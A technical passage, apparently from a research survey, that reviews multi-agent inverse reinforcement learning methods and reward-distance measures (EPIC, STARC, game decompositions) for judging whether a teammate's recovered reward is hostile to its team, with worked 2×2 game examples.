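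Yu and colleagues note that this kind of inconsistency does not arise when all agents share one reward, and they cite work suggesting that it becomes small when the rules come from a large dataset. It may also matter less in practice, since agents in a long game can react to each other through the changing state. MA-AIRL permits opposed rewards, but its theory is better supported when the agents cooperate.

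### Splitting the likelihood by agent

The long-run frequencies usually have no formula that a computer could maximise directly. Yu and colleagues replace the probability of the joint action with a *pseudolikelihood*, the product of each agent's probability of acting as it did, given what the others did:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(a_i\mid a_{-i},s;\omega_i),$$

where ω_i stands for the parameters of agent i's reward. For the two players who both like matching, the true probability of (a1,b1) is about 0.37, while the pseudolikelihood is 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.53. The numbers differ, but over a long record the same strength of preference maximises both. Yu and colleagues proved a general version of this: as the number of independent demonstrations grows, the pseudolikelihood conditions have a solution that approaches the maximiser of the joint likelihood. The proof assumes that the record comes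 from an LSBRE, and the method assumes that this equilibrium is unique.

Each agent gets its own reward at this step because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and each term in the sum contains only one agent's parameters. An observer can therefore fit the teammate's reward to the teammate's actions and take the partner's recorded actions as given. The procedure doesn't require the two rewards to be equal, opposite or otherwise related, which is a clear advantage over methods that need the analyst to decide in advance whether the agents are friends or foes.

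### A discriminator with the reward inside it

Each agent's term still contains a normalising constant that adds up over all possible trajectories. MA-AIRL estimates it by sampling trajectories from the simulated policies, which become better samplers as they come closer to the recorded ones. In practice this means training a discriminator with a particular structure,

$$D_i(s,a)=\frac{\exp\!\big(f_i(s,a)\big)}{\exp\!\big(f_i(s,a)\big)+q_i(a_i\mid s)} .$$

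Here q_i is the probability that agent i's simulated policy gives to the action. That number is already known, so f_i is the only part the discriminator has to learn. The policy then trains on

$$\log D_i-\log(1-D_i)=f_i(s,a)-\log q_i(a_i\mid s),$$

which is the estimated reward signal plus a bonus for unpredictability. The bonus stops the policy from settling on one best action when the recorded agent sometimes chose others.

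In each round of training, the policies generate trajectories, each discriminator updates on a mixture of recorded and generated behaviour, and each policy updates on the new scores. At the end the discriminator outputs ½, as in MA-GAIL, but ½ now means that exp(f_i) equals q_i. For the teammate with reward T at β = 1, f is log 0.73 = −0.31 for b1 and log 0.27 = −1.31 for b2. The difference of 1 equals the difference between this teammate's rewards for b1 and b2. For a teammate with reward −T, the two values of f are swapped, so MA-AIRL can distinguish T from −T, which MA-GAIL's final discriminator could not.

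However, a teammate with the row-swapped reward (1, 0; 3, 2) also gains one point from b1 whatever the partner does, and f is the same for it as for T. Yu and colleagues note that f approximates the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state. An advantage compares the agent's own options, so we can't use it to tell whether the agent would like its partner to do something harmful.

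To get from f to a reward, MA-AIRL splits it in two:

$$f_i(s,a_i,s')=g_i(s,a_i)+\gamma\,h_i(s')-h_i(s).$$

The terms with h have the form of potential-based shaping, so h can absorb the kind of distortion that put a reward of −18 on the helpful step in the hallway example. The method reports g as the recovered reward. Yu and colleagues cite a single-agent result that, under suitable assumptions, g and h recover the true reward and value function up to a constant. Those assumptions matter because the action determines the next room in the hallway, so a g that depends on both state and action could include the −18 just as easily as h could.

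Letting g depend on the state alone is an obvious remedy that can fail with several agents, as Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) explain in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*. In one of their tasks, a speaker that can't move tells a listener which of three landmarks to approach. The speaker observes the target's colour, which stays the same for the whole episode, and its message counts as an action. If the speaker's discriminator ignores actions, it can't distinguish a correct message from a false one. A discriminator that receives both agents' observations can, because the listener's next observation includes the message. A reward based only on a teammate's own observations would therefore be unsuitable for an observer worried about the teammate misleading its partners, because it would miss that behaviour.

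### What MA-AIRL recovered

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on simulated particles moving in a plane. In cooperative navigation, three agents try to cover three landmarks. Cooperative communication is the speaker and listener task, and keep-away is the competitive task. The researchers trained expert agents on the true rewards and recorded 200 episodes of 50 steps each. The learning methods started from policies pretrained to imitate these episodes and had no information about which tasks were cooperative.

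MA-AIRL copied the experts' behaviour closely. In cooperative navigation, the experts averaged a return of −43.2, compared with −47.5 for MA-AIRL, −52.8 for MA-GAIL and −391 for random play. In keep-away, an expert runner scored −6.80 against the expert blocker and −7.37 against MA-AIRL's copy, so the copy obstructed the runner at least as well as the expert did.

They judged the learned rewards by comparing them with the true return over trajectories. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how well their rankings agree.

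| | Pearson, MA-GAIL | Pearson, MA-AIRL | Spearman, MA-GAIL | Spearman, MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative navigation** | 0.556 | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| **Cooperative communication** | 0.612 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| **Keep-away, runner** | 0.497 | 0.720 | 0.424 | 0.534 |
| **Keep-away, blocker** | 0.392 | 0.667 | 0.653 | 0.907 |

MA-AIRL did better throughout. In cooperative navigation, its correlation stayed high, while MA-GAIL's started high and then fell sharply during training, as expected if its discriminator becomes less informative. The keep-away results were weaker than the cooperative ones on most measures, except for the blocker's Spearman value. MA-AIRL ranked trajectories from the blocker's point of view almost as well as it did for cooperating agents, though it was less accurate about the size of the differences between them.

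Yu and colleagues also found that the rewards recovered for cooperating agents were highly correlated, although the method does not assume that agents share a goal. This is encouraging for detecting hostility, since disagreement between the recovered rewards might be a warning sign.

They didn't report the matching figure for keep-away, the correlation between the runner's and the blocker's recovered rewards. The published numbers allow a rough check if we assume that the two true rewards were exact opposites over the trajectories tested. The blocker's recovered reward would then have a correlation of −0.667 with the runner's true reward, so an observer who knew the runner's goal would see clear opposition. An observer who had only the two recovered rewards might not. Those rewards have correlations of 0.720 and 0.667 with their own true rewards, so their correlation with each other could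 be anything from about −1 to +0.04. With MA-GAIL's figures, the upper end would be about +0.60, high enough for agents with opposite rewards to look like allies.

The keep-away blocker also opposed the runner openly in every episode, so the experiments show only that MA-AIRL can learn a reward for an agent that is visibly working against another. They didn't include a teammate that cooperated in the recorded episodes but would have turned on its partners in other situations, or a team of several agents with one hostile member. Both cases are much harder.

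### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

Jeon and colleagues wanted MA-AIRL to work with more agents and less simulated play. MA-AIRL trains its policies using *critics*, networks that estimate future returns from all agents' observations and actions, so each critic's input grows with the number of agents. Their version, MA-DAAC, uses a single shared critic with an attention mechanism that learns how much weight to give each of the other agents. It also reuses old simulated play instead of discarding it after each update. They tested it with up to 16 agents in a task where stationary towers guide rovers to their destinations.

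MA-DAAC's discriminators have the same form as MA-AIRL's, so the method permits opposed rewards, and keep-away was one of the test tasks. Jeon and colleagues evaluated the rewards by discarding the learned policies and training new ones on g alone. They scored each agent on a scale where random play gets 0 and the expert gets 1, then averaged over agents. In the small tasks, the rewards from both MA-DAAC and MA-AIRL produced the best new policies when each discriminator received only its own agent's observations and actions.

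That average is hard to interpret when the agents are opponents. In an exactly zero-sum game, both players' scores on this scale are the same number, which depends only on the outcome. A weak runner against an equally weak blocker could produce the same outcome as two experts and receive a perfect score. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by matching each learned agent against an expert opponent.

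More importantly, Jeon and colleagues could not reproduce the correlations that Yu and colleagues had reported. They suggest that the implementations may have differed. One difference that could matter is that their recorded experts always took the most probable action. If a teammate always plays b1, f for b2 falls without limit whether b1 is better by one point or by a hundredth of a point, so the size of the preference cannot be recovered.

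They also found that rewards with a low correlation to the true ones could still lead newly trained agents to behave like the experts. So a recovered reward might reproduce an agent's actions without resembling its goal, whether the agent is hostile or friendly. Most of these papers rely on checking that the reward generates the right behaviour, but this doesn't establish that its sign or shape is right. Correlation isn't a safe substitute either, since harmless reward shaping can change it.

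### Doing without the discriminator

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, replaced the adversarial contest with a single objective for each agent. Their method, MAMQL, learns the averaged return Q̄_i(s,a_i) that appears in the softmax rule for quantal response equilibrium. They call this a marginalised critic. It determines the agent's policy through the softmax rule, and it also determines an averaged reward,

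$$\bar R_i(s,a_i)=\bar Q_i(s,a_i)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s')\big],$$

where V_i includes the bonus for randomness. Training adjusts Q̄_i so that the implied rewards are high on recorded actions, with less credit for very large rewards, while the implied values stay low elsewhere. This objective comes from a single-agent method called IQ-Learn, which applies because the other agents' policies, once fixed, turn agent i's problem into a single-agent one.

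The averaged reward doesn't depend on what the partner does on a given occasion, so MAMQL fits a second network, a full reward over joint actions, whose average over the partners' behaviour has to equal R̄_i. Many different rewards can meet this condition. Suppose the partner in the 2×2 game plays a1 half the time. The teammate's averaged reward is then 2 for b1 and 1 for b2 under both T and the row-swapped reward. Both satisfy every condition, so the choice between them depends on any extra penalty the analyst puts on the reward network. A penalty on large entries would select neither. It would give 2 for b1 and 1 for b2 in both rows, and the teammate would appear indifferent to its partner's choice.

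Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL on three simulated games. In Gems, two agents earn 1 for each gem of their own colour and 6 for each purple gem, which they can collect only by standing on it together. In Overcooked, two cooks each earn 10 whenever either delivers a soup. In a driving game, four cars cross an intersection, and each earns 2 for arriving and loses 4 for a collision. The table gives average returns.

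| | Gems | Overcooked | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert** | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| **MAMQL** | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| **IQ-Learn with all agents' actions as input** | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| **MA-AIRL** | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL almost matched the experts in Gems and driving and reached about half their return in Overcooked. It converged in 4,000 to 13,000 episodes, while MA-AIRL needed 100,000. Haynam and colleagues also measured the squared error between true and predicted rewards and reported improvements of 3 to 300 times over the baselines.

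MA-AIRL's scores are surprisingly low for a method that came close to expert play in its own tests. In Gems it did worse than plain supervised copying, which earned about 4.5. The gap may be a different size in other games, because these are MAMQL's own benchmarks and adversarial training is known to be sensitive to its settings. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that MA-AIRL will recover a sensible reward in an unfamiliar game.

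MAMQL learns a distinct reward for each agent and places no restriction on how the rewards relate, so the agents could in principle be hostile to each other. But no agent in the three test games gained directly from another's loss. The cooks had identical rewards, the gem collectors could not take each other's coloured gems, and the drivers competed only for the right of way.

### Rotating the record

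Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025) addressed a different shortage, that of demonstrations, in *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If a group of robots would behave the same way after the whole scene was rotated by 90 degrees, each recorded episode also implies what they would do in the rotated scene. Their framework adds rotated and mirrored copies of the episodes to the record and trains the discriminators of MA-GAIL or MA-AIRL on the combined data.

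The added data helped on physical robots and in three simulated tasks, in which agents had to gather at one spot, chase prey or align their directions of movement. The robots trained with the symmetry-guided version of MA-AIRL covered a shorter total distance than those trained with ordinary MA-AIRL, at 580.8 versus 668.6 while gathering and 1,023.8 versus 1,237.7 while chasing.

Tian and colleagues also plotted the rewards recovered for one agent at one moment of the gathering task, when it was on the right-hand side of the group. The symmetry-guided reward favoured slowing down and turning back, which makes sense for an agent whose goal is to meet the others. The reward from ordinary MA-AIRL favoured accelerating further to the right. This is only one agent in one state, but it shows how a false alarm could arise, because the recovered reward made a cooperating agent look as if its goal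 was to leave.

As for opposed rewards, the theory behind the framework excludes them. Tian and colleagues consider a single reward r for the whole group and ask when the recorded joint policy is optimal for it. Their answer is that r must have the form

$$r(s,a)=-\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}\{\pi_E(a\mid s)=0\}+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where π_E is the recorded joint policy, ζ is any non-negative penalty on joint actions that the group never takes, and V is any function of the state. In a one-round game, this means that the joint action the group took must have the highest reward. Suppose a partner with reward T and a teammate with reward −T play their equilibrium, (a1,b2). The formula then implies that the group as a whole wanted b2. An observer who knows T would notice that something was wrong but could not tell which of the two agents was responsible.

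The practical algorithm is less restrictive because it keeps one discriminator per agent, which allows the agents' rewards to differ. But the experiments don't test this. All the learning agents cooperated, and the prey followed a fixed script, so the algorithm never inferred its reward.

The symmetry assumption adds a risk when a teammate may be hostile. A robot might help its partners everywhere except near the north exit, where it gets in their way. Its behaviour changes when the scene rotates, so the assumption is false for this robot. The rotated copies would show it obstructing partners at the other three exits and helping them at the north exit, neither of which it did. The discriminator would then train on data that hides the fact that the robot obstructs its partners only near the north exit.

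## How can one tell whether a recovered reward opposes the team's objective?

Correlating the teammate's recovered reward function with the team objective T is a reasonable first check for conflict, but the correlation can be strongly negative for a loyal teammate and strongly positive for a saboteur. In the LessWrong discussion *how can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, one contributor suggests this measure for two players' payoffs. A zero-sum game scores −1, a game with identical payoffs scores +1, and a game with independent payoffs scores 0.

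### What the correlation compares

Let x stand for one situation, meaning a state, a joint action and the next state. The recovered reward R̂ and the team objective T each assign a number to x. The observer also gives x a weight w(x), and the weights add up to 1. The correlation is then

$$\rho_w(\hat R,T)=\frac{\sum_x w(x)\,(\hat R(x)-\bar R)(T(x)-\bar T)}{\sqrt{\sum_x w(x)(\hat R(x)-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x w(x)(T(x)-\bar T)^2}},$$

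where R̄ and T̄ are the weighted averages of the two rewards. *Anti-correlation* means that ρ_w is below zero. If either reward is constant over the situations that have any weight, the correlation doesn't exist. All the correlations given so far for the 2×2 game put equal weight on its four outcomes. The figures for MA-AIRL are a different quantity, because they compare returns over whole trajectories.

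The choice of weights can decide whether a reward counts as opposing the team's objective. For the teammate that earns 1 for matching its partner's number and 0 otherwise, the reward has zero correlation with T under equal weights. The correlation is 0.51 if 90% of the weight is on outcomes where the partner plays a1, and −0.51 if 90% is on outcomes where the partner plays a2. This teammate helps a partner who plays a1 and hurts one who plays a2, so the observer has to say which partner they mean.

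The weights need to cover actions that the teammate could have taken but didn't, because comparing those actions with the ones it took matters most. Using the frequencies in the record as weights leaves out this comparison. If the teammate always played b1, every outcome with b2 has a weight of zero. T then takes the values 3 and 1, depending on the partner, while the row-swapped reward (1, 0; 3, 2) takes the values 1 and 3. Their correlation is −1, although both rewards favour b1 over b2.

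### Shaping can reverse the sign

Suppose a team's task has two states, A and B, and the teammate alone chooses the next state. The team earns a reward of 1 for every step that ends in B, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. We then apply potential-based shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −10.

| Step | Team objective | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A to A** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A to B** | 1 | −9 | −8 |
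| **B to A** | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **B to B** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Under the reward in the last column, the best policy is still to go to B and stay there, even though this reward penalizes entering B and favors leaving it. Its correlation with the team objective is about −0.62 when the four steps are weighted equally. Starting from A, going to B earns −8 once and then 2 per step, for a return of 10, while staying in A earns nothing. Starting from B, staying earns 20, while leaving once and coming back earns 19.

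The agent can't profit from repeatedly collecting the 10 points for leaving B, because returning to B carries a penalty. On a round trip from A, the shaping reward is −9 for moving to B and +10 for moving back one step later. Discounted by 0.9, the 10 is worth 9, so the trip adds nothing to the return. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that no policy can raise its shaped return by looping.

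A reward that opposes T can also correlate positively with it. Reversing every sign in the last column gives (0, 8, −10, −2), which has a correlation of +0.62 with T. This reward is a shaped version of −T, and an agent that pursues it goes to A and stays there. The same distortion can affect every agent's reward in a Markov game, by the result of Lu and colleagues.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a remedy called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first converts each reward into a canonical form, which is the same for every shaped version of that reward, and only then computes the correlation. The canonical form is

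$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from distributions that the analyst chooses. Raising Φ in the current state s lowers the first term and raises −R(s,A,S′) by the same amount. Raising Φ in the next state s′ raises the first term and lowers γR(s′,A,S′) by the same amount. The last term removes any constant added to every reward.

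For the shaped reward in the table, with uniform distributions, the average reward for a step out of A is −4, the average for a step out of B is 6, and the overall average is 1. So

$$\begin{aligned}
C(A\to A)&=0+0.9(-4)-(-4)-0.9(1)=-0.5\\
C(A\to B)&=-8+0.9(6)-(-4)-0.9(1)=0.5\\
C(B\to A)&=10+0.9(-4)-6-0.9(1)=-0.5\\
C(B\to B)&=2+0.9(6)-6-0.9(1)=0.5
\end{aligned}$$

The original team objective has the same four numbers in canonical form. Its average is 0.5 for steps out of either state, so putting it in canonical form subtracts 0.5 from each entry. The correlation between the two canonical forms is now 1.

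EPIC turns this correlation into a distance,

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho\big(C(R_A),C(R_B)\big)}{2}},$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, so only values above that indicate anti-correlation. Without the canonical form, the shaped reward would be at a distance of 0.90 from the team objective. With it, the distance is 0, while −T is at a distance of 1 whether or not somebody has shaped it.

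Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits the harm. If an agent optimises R_B instead of R_A, its loss as measured by R_A is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B),$$

where K is larger when the analyst's weights neglect steps that the optimal policies take. The bound is loose. In the two-state example K is 4, so the bound is more than 400 times the distance, while the worst possible loss is 10. It would reassure an observer only if the distance were a few hundredths or less.

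A large distance does not guarantee harm. Gleave and colleagues point out that no reward distance can guarantee harm in every environment, because in some, the next state is random whatever the agent does. In such an environment, a teammate with reward −T would have a distance of 1 but could not hurt anybody.

### Taking the rules of the game into account

EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, so an observer can apply it without knowing them, and the comparison carries over to new environments. However, its canonical form also averages over steps that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where its values may be badly wrong. The paper's measure, DARD, instead draws the next states from the game's actual transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*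 (2025) addresses a related problem, in which the observer has sampled only a few of the possible steps. Both problems matter for a recovered reward because a neural network trained on one team's play can output almost anything for steps that don't appear in that play.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a whole family of distances that use the transition probabilities. To compute one, the analyst puts both rewards into a canonical form, divides each by its size, and measures the distance between the results. One of their canonical forms, called VAL, requires the analyst to choose any policy π and compute its expected return V^π under the reward in question:

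$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

In the two-state example with a random policy, V^π under the shaped reward is 5 in A and 15 in B. The four entries are −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, the same as with EPIC.

VAL also takes the expectation over the next state, which removes some differences between rewards that EPIC leaves in. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both cases has the same expected value as a reward of 0 in A and 2 in B, so an agent has no reason to behave differently under them, and VAL removes the difference. As a result, a STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

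In a given environment, a small STARC distance also guarantees that an agent can't lose much under T by moving to a policy that R̂ ranks higher. A large distance guarantees that R̂ ranks some policy above another that is much better under T. The second guarantee is more relevant to detecting hostility, although the teammate might never choose between those two policies.

Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 measures tracked regret, here the loss from optimising the wrong reward. They used 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, each with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC distance. Details of the calculation mattered a lot, as the correlation fell to 0.052 when the EPIC canonical form was combined with a different way of measuring size and distance.

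The distances are harder to estimate in continuous environments. In a simulated task in which a robot arm reaches for a target, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and four others. The estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy, 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite. These estimates are in the right order, but the shaped copy's true distance is 0. They attribute the error to their estimation method, in which all noise increases the estimated distance. An observer could use such estimates to judge which of several teammates is furthest from the team objective, but a fixed cut-off for hostility would be unreliable.

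*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) studies how far a recovered reward can be from the true one when the IRL method assumes the wrong model of the agent's behaviour. It measures the difference with a STARC distance, halved so that it runs from 0 to 1.

### Rewards for what the partner does

EPIC and STARC are single-agent measures. To apply them directly to a game, the observer would have to treat the joint action as one action, as if a single controller chose every agent's action. This introduces a second distortion, unrelated to shaping.

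In the 2×2 game, where T is (3, 2; 1, 0), a method might give the teammate the reward (−7, −8; 1, 0), which is T with 10 points subtracted whenever the partner plays a1. The correlation between this reward and T is −0.83. But under both, the teammate earns one point more from b1 than from b2 whichever action the partner takes, so b1 is the best choice against every partner policy. EPIC doesn't help, because in a game with one state its canonical form only subtracts the overall average, which leaves the correlation at −0.83.

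Game theorists have a name for the part of the reward that causes the trouble. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, split every finite one-round game into three components, one of which is *nonstrategic*. *Decomposition of games* (2019) describes this component as the one in which a player's payoff depends only on the other players' strategies. Candogan and colleagues show that adding any function of the others' actions to a player's payoff leaves its incentives alone, and so leaves the equilibria of the game unchanged. To remove the component, they make each player's payoffs average zero over that player's own actions. For the teammate, that means

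$$\tilde r_2(a_1,a_2)=r_2(a_1,a_2)-\frac{1}{|A_2|}\sum_{a_2'}r_2(a_1,a_2'),$$

where |A₂| is the number of actions the teammate has. The observer applies the same subtraction to T, again averaging over the teammate's actions, because the question is what the teammate can do to the team's reward. Both T and (−7, −8; 1, 0) become (0.5, −0.5; 0.5, −0.5), and their correlation is 1.

The subtraction changes the verdict on most of the rewards in the running example:

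| Teammate's reward | Raw correlation with T | After subtraction | What the teammate plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(−7, −8; 1, 0)** | −0.83 | 1 | always b1 |
| **(7, 8; −1, 0)** | 0.83 | −1 | always b2 |
| **(1, 0; 3, 2), T with its rows swapped** | −0.60 | 1 | always b1 |
| **(0, 1; 0, 1), saving battery** | −0.45 | −1 | always b2 |
| **(1, 0; 0, 1), matching** | 0 | 0 | b1 against a1, b2 against a2 |
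| **(−2, −3; −1, 0), from a suspicious prior** | −0.80 | 0 | b1 against a1, b2 against a2 |

The second row is the dangerous case because the teammate picks the harmful action every time, yet an observer relying on the raw correlation would judge it cooperative. The robot that saves its battery also scores −1 after the subtraction, because the adjusted score measures whether a teammate's preferences between its own actions oppose the team's objective, regardless of the reason.

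Raw correlation is also symmetric, so it can't represent a case where one player works against another who doesn't work against them. Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion proposed an asymmetric measure that resembles the subtraction. It ranks Bob's options by how good they are for Alice and again by how good they are for Bob, then compares the two rankings. In the prisoner's dilemma the rankings are reversed, so Bob counts as completely unaligned with Alice even though he is only pursuing his own interests.

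The nonstrategic component accounts for four of the eight dimensions in a two-player 2×2 game, and ten of the fifty when each player has five actions, according to the formulas from Candogan and colleagues. Choices in a one-round record don't depend on these dimensions, so any values a method outputs for them come from its prior or penalty.

The other two components are the *potential* part, which Candogan and colleagues associate with common interests, and the *harmonic* part, which they associate with conflict. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the same decomposition. The size of the harmonic part is not a reliable measure of hostility, as the 2×2 game shows. When the partner has reward T and the teammate has −T, the partner gains 2 by moving to a1 and the teammate gains 1 by moving to b2. One shared function describes all of these gains, so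 the harmonic part is zero even though the players' rewards are exact opposites. The harm that the teammate does to the partner is in the partner's nonstrategic component. Candogan and colleagues say that this component is fundamental to how well the players fare in equilibrium, so one can safely ignore it when predicting choices but not when measuring harm.

### When the partner reacts to the teammate

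The subtraction is safe in a single round because the teammate can't affect what the partner does, but over several rounds the teammate may be able to. Suppose the game lasts two rounds with γ = 0.9. The partner plays a1 in the first round. In the second, it repeats a1 if the teammate chose b1 and switches to a2 if the teammate chose b2.

A teammate with reward T plays b1 twice, and the team earns 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7. A teammate with reward (−7, −8; 1, 0) now does better by playing b2 first. It gets −7 − 6.3 = −13.3 if it plays b1 in both rounds, but −8 + 0.9 = −7.1 if it plays b2 and then b1, because the partner has stopped playing a1. The team's return drops to 2 + 0.9 = 2.9. The row-swapped reward leads to the same behaviour, because the teammate gets 2.7 if it starts with b2 and 1.9 if it starts with b1. So two rewards that were harmless in one round lower the team's return once the teammate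 can drive the partner towards a2.

The size of the term matters. If the teammate's reward is T plus k points whenever the partner plays a1, starting with b1 is better as long as k is above about −3.1, so a mild dislike of a1 would not justify giving up points in T.

Research on *Markov potential games* has found the same effect. In such a game, one shared function captures how any agent's return changes when that agent alone changes its policy. In *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021), Leonardos, Overman and colleagues call the rest of an agent's return a "dummy term" because it depends only on the other agents' policies. They show that a Markov game can lack a shared function even if each state, taken alone, is a potential game. This can happen because the agents' actions move the game between states, so a payoff that an agent can't influence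 now may depend on what it did earlier. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) gives an example in which the players face the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs at every stage. The one-shot game is a potential game, but the multi-stage game isn't a Markov potential game.

The conditions that restore the shared function help an observer judge when partner-only terms can be ignored. One sufficient condition, from Leonardos and colleagues, is that every state is a potential game and the agents' actions don't affect the transitions. *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026), a model of traffic, assumes that no flow of travellers has more than a negligible influence on how the system evolves. That is plausible for one car among thousands, but much less so for a team of two, in which the partner watches the teammate and adapts.

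If the partner's policy is known, an observer can remove both distortions by combining the two ideas. The observer holds that policy fixed and computes VAL in the resulting single-agent problem, averaging over the partner's actions. This gives the advantage of each of the teammate's actions, including its effect on what the partner does later. The observer then correlates the advantages under R̂ with those under T. In the one-round game, the reward (−7, −8; 1, 0) has a correlation of 1. In the two-round game, with equal weights and a random policy for π, its correlation is −0.77, because starting with b1 has an advantage of −3.1 under this reward and +1.4 under T. Each new partner policy creates a new single-agent problem and requires a new calculation. Skalse and colleagues leave the multi-agent setting to future work, so their guarantees cover each such problem separately.

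### A test by consequences

A correlation, however well adjusted, gives weight to choices that the teammate would never make. The alternative is to let a simulated teammate optimise the recovered reward and see what happens to the team. The measure that the questioner in the LessWrong discussion accepted, proposed by Vanessa Kosoy, compares the outcome with the best and the worst that the player could have caused. Write π̂ for a policy that is optimal for R̂ against the partner's policy π_{−i}, and J_T for the team's expected return. The score is

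$$\kappa=\frac{J_T(\hat\pi,\pi_{-i})-\min_{\pi_i}J_T(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}{\max_{\pi_i}J_T(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\min_{\pi_i}J_T(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}.$$

A score of 1 means the teammate did as much for the team as it could, and 0 means it did as much damage as it could. Shaping can't change the score because it doesn't change which policies are optimal, and partner-only terms affect the score only if they affect what the teammate does.

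In the one-round game, T, its row-swapped version and (−7, −8; 1, 0) all score 1, while −T and the battery reward score 0. The matching reward scores 1 against a partner who plays a1 and 0 against one who plays a2. In the two-round game, the best result the teammate could have produced for the team is 5.7, and the worst is 2, from playing b2 twice. The teammate with reward (−7, −8; 1, 0) produces 2.9, which gives a score of 0.24.

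Any score below 1 means that the team got less than the teammate could have given it, but a teammate can score below 1 merely because its own goal takes up some of its time. Comparing the score with a reference point helps to tell whether the teammate is hostile. In the two-round game, a teammate choosing at random would score 0.5, so one that scores 0.24 is worse for the team than random choice. In other games, the natural reference might be a teammate that stands still or a vacant place on the team.

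On its own, the formula grades only an outcome, so a player with opposed interests could get a perfect score by acting against its own interests. One participant in the discussion objected to the formula on these grounds, arguing that alignment is a property of agents and their incentives. The objection is much weaker here because R̂ determines the policy, so the score describes what the recovered incentives lead to with a particular partner.

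The test can also fail to give a single answer. If the teammate can't affect the team's return, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined, as it should be. If several policies are optimal for R̂, they may have very different scores. Under the reward (−2.5, −2.5; −1, 0), for example, the teammate is indifferent when the partner plays a1, so its score there could be anything from 0 to 1. The observer should report that range, because which optimal policy the software returns is arbitrary.

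Gleave and colleagues raise two objections to judging a reward by training a policy on it. The first is that training may fail and make a good reward look bad. When testing for hostility, it is more worrying that a poorly trained saboteur may do little damage, leading the observer to conclude that its reward is harmless. The second objection is that a wrong reward can happen to produce the right behaviour. For example, the team may rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, while the recovered reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as A is available, both rankings lead the teammate to A and the score is 1. If A becomes unreachable, the recovered reward leads the teammate to C, the worst option for the team, and the score is 0. An observer with a simulator can look for such cases by removing options, changing the starting state and substituting other partners, then recording the lowest score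 along with the average.

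## Why can a cooperative and a hostile reward explain the same behaviour?

An observer must settle on one recovered reward before measuring how far it opposes the team, but the same record of behaviour usually fits many rewards, some hostile and some not. Some differences among these rewards are harmless, because shaping never changes which policies are optimal and a term that depends only on the partner's action can't change the teammate's choice in a single round. The dangerous rewards match T on everything the teammate did but differ from it on something the teammate might do later.

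### What one equilibrium leaves open

Freihaut and Ramponi define the feasible reward set for an observed Nash equilibrium π*. It contains every combination of rewards, one per agent, that makes π* an equilibrium:

$$V_i^{\pi^*}(s)\;\ge\;V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi^*_{-i})}(s)\quad\text{for every agent } i,\text{ state } s\text{ and policy }\pi_i .$$

A February 2025 version of Freihaut and Ramponi's paper has a strict inequality here. That can't be right, because π_i ranges over all policies, including the observed one, and no policy does better than itself. The version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year has the weak inequality, but its definition for several observed equilibria still has the strict one.

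For a *pure* equilibrium, in which every agent picks one action with certainty in each state, the definition leads to an explicit formula. If everyone follows the equilibrium, agent i's return from state s is V_i(s). If agent i alone takes another action once and then goes back to the equilibrium, its return falls short of V_i(s) by some amount A_i(s,a), which can't be negative. Each return is an immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so solving for the immediate reward gives

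$$R_i(s,a)=V_i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s')-A_i(s,a),$$

with A_i = 0 for the observed joint action. The first two terms are a shaping term with Φ = −V_i. Apart from shaping, then, the observer learns only that the observed action was at least as good as the alternatives, and not by how much.

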